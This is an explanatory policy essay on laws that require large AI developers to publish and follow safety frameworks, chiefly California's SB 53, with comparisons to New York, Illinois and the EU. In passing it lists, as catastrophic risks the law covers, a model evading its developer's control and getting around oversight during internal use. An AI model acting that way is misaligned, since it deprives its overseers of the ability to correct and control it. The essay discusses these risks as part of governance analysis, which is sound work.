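# Mandatory Publication of AI Safety Frameworks: Does It Make Them Stronger or Weaker?

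## AI safety frameworks and the laws that require their publication

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds them. These dangers typically include help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. A California law requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one from 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union imposes some of the same requirements through a different legal mechanism.

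Supporters and critics disagree about whether compulsory publication strengthens or weakens AI safety frameworks. Supporters expect outside scrutiny to push companies towards stronger safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, adds that disclosure gives governments the evidence they need for later rules. Critics expect companies to promise less if they can be held to their promises. A commenter on the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argued that California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject.

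### One danger, from threshold to release

In most frameworks, the company's central promise is that if a model proves to have a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place before the company goes further. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are a typical example. METR, a research group that originally proposed such frameworks, compares them with those of eleven other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

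OpenAI begins with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that is supposed to trigger stated safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as ordinary AI tools improve, which would happen if OpenAI compared each new model with the tools then on the market.

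OpenAI then tests the model, trying to draw out its full ability, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. To test for biological risks, developers commonly work with biologists to write questions about weapons-related work, then compare the model's long answers with those of experts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also ran trials of how much the model helped novices and checked how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen. The results are rarely a clear yes or no. OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium" because they could help experts with planning related to known threats. It later judged that a version of its deep research system, before safeguards were added, was close to giving novices meaningful help.

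If a new model reaches the High level, OpenAI's framework calls for two kinds of safeguards. During development, security controls must protect the model, chiefly against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Before release, OpenAI must also add protections against misuse, such as limits on who gets access or filters on what the model will answer. OpenAI does not deploy the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The level above High, "Critical," covers models that could help an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without a human. At that level, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

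Much depends on how the company interprets words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Other companies set different thresholds, or at least word them differently. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set its first threshold at significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft rates meaningful help to someone with that sort of education as "high" and help that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person as "critical", so it is not obvious which rating would apply to help for the novice in OpenAI's framework. Readers therefore cannot tell from the labels which company is more cautious.

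The twelve frameworks that METR compared also differ in what they contain. All twelve describe safeguards at release, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capability during testing, a notable gap because every later step depends on the test results.

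### From voluntary promises to statutes

METR proposed AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later, for a total of twenty. By December 2025, METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

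California's first attempt at legislation, SB 1047, went further than the law the state eventually passed. It would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training began, build in the means to shut a model down completely, and undergo annual independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence, and an expert group wrote a report on what that might look like. That process led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits for some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

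The legislature justified the act by finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. These findings open the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. California thus attached legal duties to a document that companies had designed for themselves, under no legal obligation. Much of the later dispute comes from this change in the document's legal status.

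### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which risks

Whether a company must publish a framework depends on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and a company that has trained one or started to is a "frontier developer". Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, must publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

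Both thresholds are proxies, and the compute threshold is the less reliable one. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below it. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover only its frontier models, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is exempt however capable it is. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, because it required California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Any change would need a new vote of the legislature.

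The risks that count are narrow and very large. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
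- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The qualifications narrow the definition considerably. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step falls outside the second category, because there is human oversight. The act also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The definition does not cover discrimination or most everyday harms from AI. It can cover fraud by an unsupervised model, since the act counts theft by false pretense as theft, but only if the harm passes the same very high thresholds.

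Within that field, a framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, which now stand in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
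5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff actually carry out the process;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

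OpenAI's biological rules, for instance, would mostly fall under topics two to four. The tenth topic, the least familiar, covers even models that no customer has used, on the reasoning that a company's own staff may be the first people to rely on a dangerous system.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may include these in its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that usually accompanies a release. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. It sends its summaries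 of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them.

### Four duties that often run together

To say that a law "requires safety frameworks" can mean at least four things. For example, a company might promise not to release any model above its biological risk threshold without a filter that blocks questions about weapons. A *publication duty* requires the company to put that promise on its website. An *adherence duty* makes it unlawful to release the model without the filter. A *minimum standard* would set how well the filter must work, or how much risk may remain, regardless of the company's preference. *Verification* means that someone outside the company checks whether the filter exists and whether the tests took place. Without a minimum standard, a company could publish a weak promise, keep it, and pass an honest audit.

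The three American states impose the first two duties in almost the same words. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework or face civil penalties. None of the three sets a minimum standard. SB 53 lets the company choose its standards and methods, as Singer and Phillips-Robins point out, and then holds the company to them. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends this as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

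New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then replaced the text with one that closely follows California's and omits the prohibition. One small difference remains. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten topics, while a framework in California need only describe how the company approaches them. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according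 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* directs the auditor to report whether the company has substantially complied, which includes whether it has followed its own framework. The act gives the auditor no standard for judging whether the framework itself is any good. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

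The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks those models create, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This is a loose kind of minimum standard, since the Act sets no fixed level of safety. The Act covers a wider range of risks than California's law. A European Commission statement in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside cybersecurity and loss of human control. The Act contains no general duty to publish a framework. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to writing and implementing one, but the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance by other means.

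In Europe, the regulator is responsible for verification. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

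| Jurisdiction | Publish a framework | Adhere to it | Meet a minimum standard | Submit to verification | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Yes | Yes | No | No audit duty | 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Yes | Yes | No | No audit duty | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: annual independent audit | Act from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
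| European Union (AI Act) | No general duty | Only as a commitment under the voluntary Code | In part: a duty to mitigate risks, with no fixed level | Yes: the Commission may evaluate models and demand information | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

As of early December 2026, California's publication duty is the only one of these in force, so any direct evidence of how such a duty affects frameworks comes from its first eleven months. Congress could still suspend it. A bipartisan draft bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it yet.

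## What the duty to follow a framework requires and leaves open

SB 53 requires a company to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, however strong or weak the framework's promises are. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets out the consequences of breaking those promises and when they apply.

### The wording of the statute

The duty to follow a framework has no exception for honest mistakes. If a company promises in its framework to have outside testing done before every release and then forgets to arrange it, the company has broken the law on a plain reading. The severity of the violation affects only the size of the penalty.

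A separate provision bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have followed their frameworks. The provision exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so a sincere but careless claim that a model had passed its tests would not qualify. The exception covers only statements, so a company that reasonably but wrongly believed it had followed its framework could escape a penalty for saying so and still owe one for the breach.

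The provision binds smaller frontier developers as well as large ones, but the penalty section names only the large ones. It is hard to see what California could do under this act to a small developer that lied.

A company may change its framework at any time without approval or advance notice, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The act does not define "material" or set a test for a good justification.

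A company presumably must still follow the parts of its framework that it redacts, because the duty applies to the full framework and the redacted version is only the public copy. The company must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the public has no way of noticing if the company breaks a redacted promise. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the company and a federal government body, and this exception could matter more in practice than redactions.

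The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with a framework duty, which takes in just over $500 million a year. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a release that ignored five promises might be one violation or five. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Competitors, customers and people harmed by a model keep whatever rights they have under other laws. The penalty is the act's only remedy for a broken framework, so a court order stopping a release would have to rest on another law.

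These terms were tougher in earlier versions of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. The changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers.

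### What adherence adds to publication

Under the adherence duty, the company that promised a filter for questions about weapons breaks the law by releasing its model without one. Its report on the model must also summarise the steps it took "to fulfill the requirements" of its framework. If the company admits in the report that there is no filter, it gives the Attorney General much of the evidence needed to prove the violation, but if it claims that there is one, it commits a second violation.

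The duty to follow a framework also makes it harder to abandon a promise silently. A company with a voluntary framework can stop following part of it and leave the old text online, so people remain reassured. A rule about publishing changes would not prevent this, because the document hasn't changed. Under SB 53, ignoring the text is a breach. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise has to remove it from the framework and, if the change is material, publicly explain the change.

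The most practical benefit of the adherence duty may be the protection it gives whistleblowers. SB 53 covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. An employee may know that the company didn't run a test its framework promised, yet be unable to judge whether the model endangers the public. Without the adherence duty, skipping the test would not violate the act, and the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger existed.

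The new protection covers these employees when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they tell a journalist. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

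Staff outside the safety teams benefit less directly, through California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report violations of state or federal law to the authorities, and SB 53 leaves it in place. Since breaking a framework promise now violates state law, an engineer who notices a broken promise and reports it to the authorities is protected too. Contractors have less protection because legislators removed them from the new provisions before the final vote.

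### Four hard cases

Suppose a company publishes a framework saying that it does very little about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk is remote. The company could easily comply with that framework, so any breach would have to come from the document itself. The act defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General could argue that a page disclaiming all three is not a framework. A company that skipped some of the ten required topics would also be in breach. But a thin paragraph on each topic probably satisfies the act, which requires only an account of how the company "approaches" them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill in much this way. Its analysis describes a duty to explain "whether and how" companies assess and reduce these risks, and "whether" leaves room for a company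 to say that it does not.

A company can lawfully do little, but giving a false reason for its inaction puts it at legal risk. If it says "We think the risk remote" when its own tests point the other way, it has made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the good-faith exception is unlikely to protect it.

*A promise hedged with "where appropriate".* Suppose a framework promises misuse filters "where appropriate", and the company releases a dangerous model without one. If its staff considered a filter and decided against it, there is probably no breach, because the company did what it promised. If nobody considered the question, the Attorney General has a decent argument that there was a breach, because the phrase commits the company to judging whether a filter is appropriate, even though it does not commit the company to using one. This would be hard to prove, because only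 internal records or a witness could show whether the company had decided against a filter or never considered one. An early dispute under SB 53, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, depended on how to interpret a condition in a framework.

Suppose a company's tests show on 1 March that a new model has crossed its biological threshold. On 2 March the company raises the threshold, and on 3 March it releases the model without the safeguards that the old threshold would have triggered. It publishes the new framework, with a justification, on 1 April. The act does not clearly forbid this. One could argue that the company must comply with the framework on its website, so the old threshold still applied on 3 March. But the act allows 30 days to publish a change, which suggests that the change can take effect before it appears online.

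Two things limit a company's ability to avoid a threshold by rewriting it before release. First, the company's report on the model is due no later than the release, and a report that concealed the change could well be misleading. Second, a company that rewrites the threshold the day after release has already broken the framework then in force, and the act has no provision that lets a later amendment cure the breach. A company could also bind itself further by promising in its framework that, for example, its board will approve every change, so that skipping the board would be a breach. The act requires companies to describe how they update their frameworks, but it does not require any such safeguard.

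Suppose a company promised a filter and installs one that blocks almost nothing. If the promise is read literally, the company has complied. The Attorney General could argue that "implement" must mean something more than "comply with", and that courts must construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". But that instruction applies to the act, and a court might hesitate to read a company's own document as liberally. To hold that the filter had to work well, the court would have to supply a standard that the legislature left out.

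A company that installs a useless filter may breach other promises in its framework. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which a useless filter does not do. Every framework must also describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deciding on a release. If a company has promised such a review, a filter that blocks almost nothing suggests that the company either skipped the review or disregarded its result. And if the company calls the filter effective in its system card, that statement is misleading, which may be easier to prove than a breach of the framework.

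### The criticism that the law sets no level of safety

A company that wants to do little can therefore usually do so lawfully if it is open about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this its main complaint about standards in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025). The group argued that the act requires no "level of sufficiency" and that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" because it does not think the risks are important. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing an update. Even if it found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the act would not require it to reduce that risk.

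This reading of the statute is mostly right, but if a company's framework promises to deal with such a risk, the company must do so. The group called SB 53 a good first step towards transparency but objected to copying it into federal law, which Congress might take years to update. It said a better model was New York's bill, which at that time still banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The group quotes Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the act "does a little, not enough."

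Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* is harsher. It scores the act against ten principles for governing AI, rates it no higher than "partial" on any, and concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That goes too far, because an intention that the Attorney General can enforce is worth more than one that a company can drop without telling anyone. The analysis is more convincing when it lists what the act lacks, such as any power to prohibit a release.

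Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, defended it shortly before it took effect, arguing that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" once models become more capable or competition intensifies. This answers only part of the criticism, because a company can still abandon a commitment. But it has to do so publicly and give a reason, which gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object. The statute doesn't determine whether they will object or whether the company will care, since both depend on incentives.

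Anthropic's arrangements also show a limit to the argument. The company wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law's requirements or differ from them. A promise made only in the voluntary policy is probably outside the adherence duty, so Anthropic could drop it without the notice that SB 53 requires. The Attorney General might object that the act defines a framework by its content, not its title, and that the voluntary policy fits the definition well. The ban on misleading statements applies to both documents, but a company that can divide its promises between them has considerable say over which ones it is legally bound to keep.

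The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 offered a defence based on timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks, and that letting policymakers and outside experts see it would allow them to base policy on evidence without stifling innovation. A state that fixed detailed standards first might require measures that turn out not to work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report on the opposite risk, that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. SB 53 is an attempt to gather the evidence without simply waiting for it. Singer, a lead writer of the expert group's report, and Phillips-Robins call the law's measures "evidence-generating".

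Published frameworks would give legislators little evidence, however, if companies could fill them with hedges such as "where appropriate". SB 53 also makes nobody responsible for turning that evidence into standards. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations concern only which models and companies the act should cover, so a minimum level of safety would need a new bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the expert group's report as stating that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. The report supports beginning with disclosure more than it supports the act as passed, which has no independent check.

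### How the European Union, New York and Illinois differ

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice does set a standard for the quality of frameworks. Companies that sign it commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, at an acceptable level. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must state and justify its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, divide risks into tiers, and describe the safeguards for each tier. It must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

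A framework that promised almost nothing would plainly fail this test. Companies would also find it harder to change a threshold at the last minute, because they must confirm their framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and explain how and why they changed it in a dated changelog for every update. The Code addresses promises kept in letter only by calling for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Companies still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to defend the choice to a regulator.

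That regulator, the Commission's AI Office, receives the full framework under the official chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), while the public may see only a summary. In California, anyone can read the framework, apart from redactions, but the act gives no official the task of reviewing it. The European arrangement needs a regulator with enough expert staff, and the chapter's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. In California, outsiders have to be able to tell when a developer isn't following its framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international schemes by the think tank CSIS, treats redacted or summarised publication as a common way to protect commercially sensitive information.

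New York and Illinois use the same verbs as California for the duty to follow a framework, but they punish repeat violations more heavily than California does. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as does the Illinois Senate's version of that state's act. Both leave enforcement to the Attorney General and rule out private lawsuits under the act.

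New York's requirement for detail might cause problems for a framework that promises almost nothing, since a company can hardly describe in detail how it "handles" a risk it ignores. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, including rules that require companies to send it their frameworks. Such a rule would give New York an official recipient for frameworks, which California lacks. The office's power probably does not extend to setting a level of safety.

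Illinois's annual auditor could make the most difference to promises hedged with words like "appropriate". The General Assembly's text of the act requires the auditor to describe any material deviation from the act's framework requirements and the reasons for it, and grants access to the internal material reasonably necessary for the job. With that access, the auditor could find out whether anyone at the company ever decided that a filter was not "appropriate".

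## The incentives: how publication could strengthen or weaken a framework

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but the company decides how much to promise. Publication can make an ambitious promise more rewarding, while a legal duty to keep it makes it more burdensome. Supporters of SB 53 focus on the first effect and critics on the second. Each side relies on several assumptions about how outsiders and companies behave, some much more plausible than others.

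### Why publication might strengthen a framework

California's legislators thought that transparency could advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", according to the findings in AGORA's copy of the act. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published before the bill passed, argued more specifically that if the largest developers had to publish their frameworks, the public and policymakers could tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones, and companies could not withdraw the documents as models became more powerful.

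For publication to make anyone safer, outsiders have to read the frameworks, recognise the weak ones and have some way to penalise the companies behind them. Those companies then have to improve their safeguards, not just the wording of their frameworks. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) calls a similar sequence the "action cycle". People notice and understand the new information and change their choices because of it, and the company notices the change and responds in a way that serves the policy's purpose. Many disclosure policies fail at some stage of this cycle. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

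Few members of the public will read a safety framework. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubted that disclosures about biological risk would do much for the average American's trust in AI companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. But specialists can read frameworks on the public's behalf, as METR did when it compared twelve of them. Weil and colleagues say such third parties play an important role in translating complex information, though they warn that these groups may have agendas of their own. An occasional comparison by a research group may not be enough, however. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that disclosure works only once it is "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use the information and the organisations that release it. A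 purchasing department that checked a developer's framework before every contract would be one example.

Readers will find it hard to tell a strong framework from a weak one. In *Transparency Policies*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) say that disclosure suits problems that are simple to explain and that people agree how to measure. They contrast five-star ratings of cars' rollover risk with toxic pollution reports, which lacked a simple measure combining a substance's toxicity with people's exposure to it. Safety frameworks look more like the pollution reports, because each company defines its own thresholds and one company's "high" may be another's "critical". Readers can still spot cruder differences, such as whether a framework states any condition for halting development, which only eight of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed did. Scrutiny is therefore more likely to lead companies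 to add a missing element than to improve an existing one.

Outsiders differ greatly in how much leverage they have. Customers probably have less reason to use theirs than they do with food labels. People read nutrition labels to protect their own health, but a business that buys access to a model gets all the benefit of the purchase and bears only a tiny share of the risk of a pandemic. Skilled staff can resign or refuse to join. Investors may worry about lawsuits or regulation. Legislators can cite a weak framework as a reason for a stricter law. This may be the most effective threat, since Fung and colleagues list avoiding tougher regulation among the reasons companies improve what they disclose.

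Companies can also respond without becoming safer. Weil and colleagues describe organisations that try to avoid detection, or that raise the numbers they have to report without changing the underlying outcome. But they also note that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution before the public and press had reacted to the figures. An AI company might likewise arrange a missing test because its managers don't want to publish a framework without one. That would be an improvement even if no outsider read the framework.

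According to Fung and colleagues' policy brief, disclosure is appropriate only where it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. Congress banned leaded petrol, rather than requiring petrol stations to label it and letting drivers choose, because legislators would not accept some communities breathing more lead than others. The same condition counts heavily against relying on disclosure alone for catastrophic risk from AI, where uneven protection is an even more serious problem. If nine developers improve their safeguards and the tenth does not, those improvements do nothing for the victims of a pandemic that the tenth company's model helped to start.

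### Why the theory of disclosure fits facts better than promises

Economists have a stronger version of the pressure argument, in which a suspicious audience is enough to make a seller reveal everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says, "There are at least six apples," the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, every seller with any apples does best to state the number. The result is known as unravelling, because each seller who discloses makes buyers think worse of those who stay silent.

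Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Write θ for the product's quality, x for everything the salesman knows, and r(x) for what he reports. E[θ | x] is the quality that a buyer would expect after seeing all the data. The salesman always has the option of showing all of it, so he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion:

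E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x]

A rational buyer who knows how salesmen behave is right on average, so the two sides must have the same average over all the data the salesman might hold. Since one side is never smaller than the other, they must be equal in every case. The salesman's report therefore conceals nothing that would change the buyer's mind.

Some of what SB 53 makes companies publish fits this theory fairly well. Suppose companies could easily report what share of dangerous biology questions their filters block. The company with the best filter would publish its figure, the runner-up would follow to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and readers would become suspicious of a company that said only that it had "tested extensively". The act supports this process by banning materially misleading statements and requiring summaries of test results with each new frontier model.

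If unravelling worked perfectly, a publication duty would be unnecessary, because companies with strong frameworks would publish them anyway and everyone would assume the worst of the rest. But METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, although twenty companies had agreed to publish one. This may be partly because Milgrom's proof requires the buyer to notice when the salesman is withholding something. An outsider does not know which tests a developer ran, so they cannot tell when a result is missing. Milgrom also showed that if a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman may report the most favourable ones. A legislator with time to read two pages of a long system card is in much the same position. Real readers may also be more trusting than the theory assumes, a possibility that experimenters have tested.

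The theory fits promises less well than test results. Grossman's argument covers statements that someone can easily check afterwards, such as the number of oranges in a box, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody has settled what "best" means. OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk is closer to the doctor's claim.

Promises differ from factual statements in a deeper way, which would remain even if companies wrote very precisely. An apple seller describes apples that are already in the box, while a company making a promise describes something it has not done yet and decides later whether to do it. However large the fine for lying, it costs an honest apple seller nothing. But a sincere company may have to pay a fine for breaking a promise, because a year later the promised test may be obsolete or the promised safeguard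 may not be ready. Heavier penalties therefore make factual statements more reliable without discouraging honest companies from making them. They also make promises more reliable, but they discourage honest companies somewhat from promising.

Grossman also considered warranties, which are a kind of promise. A buyer may be unable to judge a car's quality but can easily see when it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee it against breakdowns. Buyers assume that a seller who offers less than a full warranty has something to hide. One could treat a framework under SB 53 as a warranty and a phrase like "where appropriate" as a gap in its coverage. Suspicious readers would then hold every hedge against the company, so it would gain nothing by hedging.

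The comparison fails in practice. A car's owner knows when it breaks and collects the money, whereas a skipped safety test may have no visible effect for years, and any fine goes to the state. Grossman also assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. A company's chance of breaking its framework depends partly on what its next model can do, which even a careful developer can't fully predict.

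### Why publication might weaken a framework

Suppose a company promises in its draft framework not to release a model above its biological threshold unless a filter blocks 95 percent of test questions about weapons. Releasing the model with a filter that blocks 93 percent might cause some embarrassment while the framework is voluntary, but it is a violation once the company has a legal duty to follow the framework, even if the company tried its best. A lawyer reviewing the draft might suggest promising "appropriate misuse filters" instead, which SB 53 allows. If outsiders would object more to a missed target than to the absence of one, the company has an incentive to choose the vaguer wording.

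Enforceable promises surely burden a company more than unenforceable ones, but how much more depends on the design of the law. Anthropic's proposal would have made it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework, so that enforcement would concentrate on "purposeful misconduct". SB 53 also penalises a company for failing to follow its framework. A company that missed its target and openly admitted it would probably have been safer from penalties under Anthropic's version, and would have had less reason to delete the target in advance. However, a company that expects to break a promise can usually amend its framework first.

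Outsiders plausibly punish a breach more than vagueness, but this is much less certain. A journalist can easily report a broken promise, and the Attorney General may be able to bring a case over it, while explaining why "appropriate" is a weak word takes some expertise. SB 53 also penalises breaches and leaves vagueness almost untouched. But vagueness is easier to notice when it replaces something definite. A company that deletes its 95 percent target attracts attention that a company without one does not, because readers can compare the old and new versions.

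If this is right, dilution should appear mostly in first frameworks and in passages about newly recognised dangers, and less often in promises a company has already published. Removing an existing promise would have been easiest before 1 January 2026, when the duty to justify changes began.

Companies do not necessarily behave less safely when they promise less, though people usually assume they do without saying so. If the company was never going to meet its 95 percent target, deleting the target makes the framework more honest without making any model more dangerous. But the deletion matters a great deal if the target was the reason engineers got another month to improve the filter. Some people inside companies, including Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, have criticised rigid commitments.

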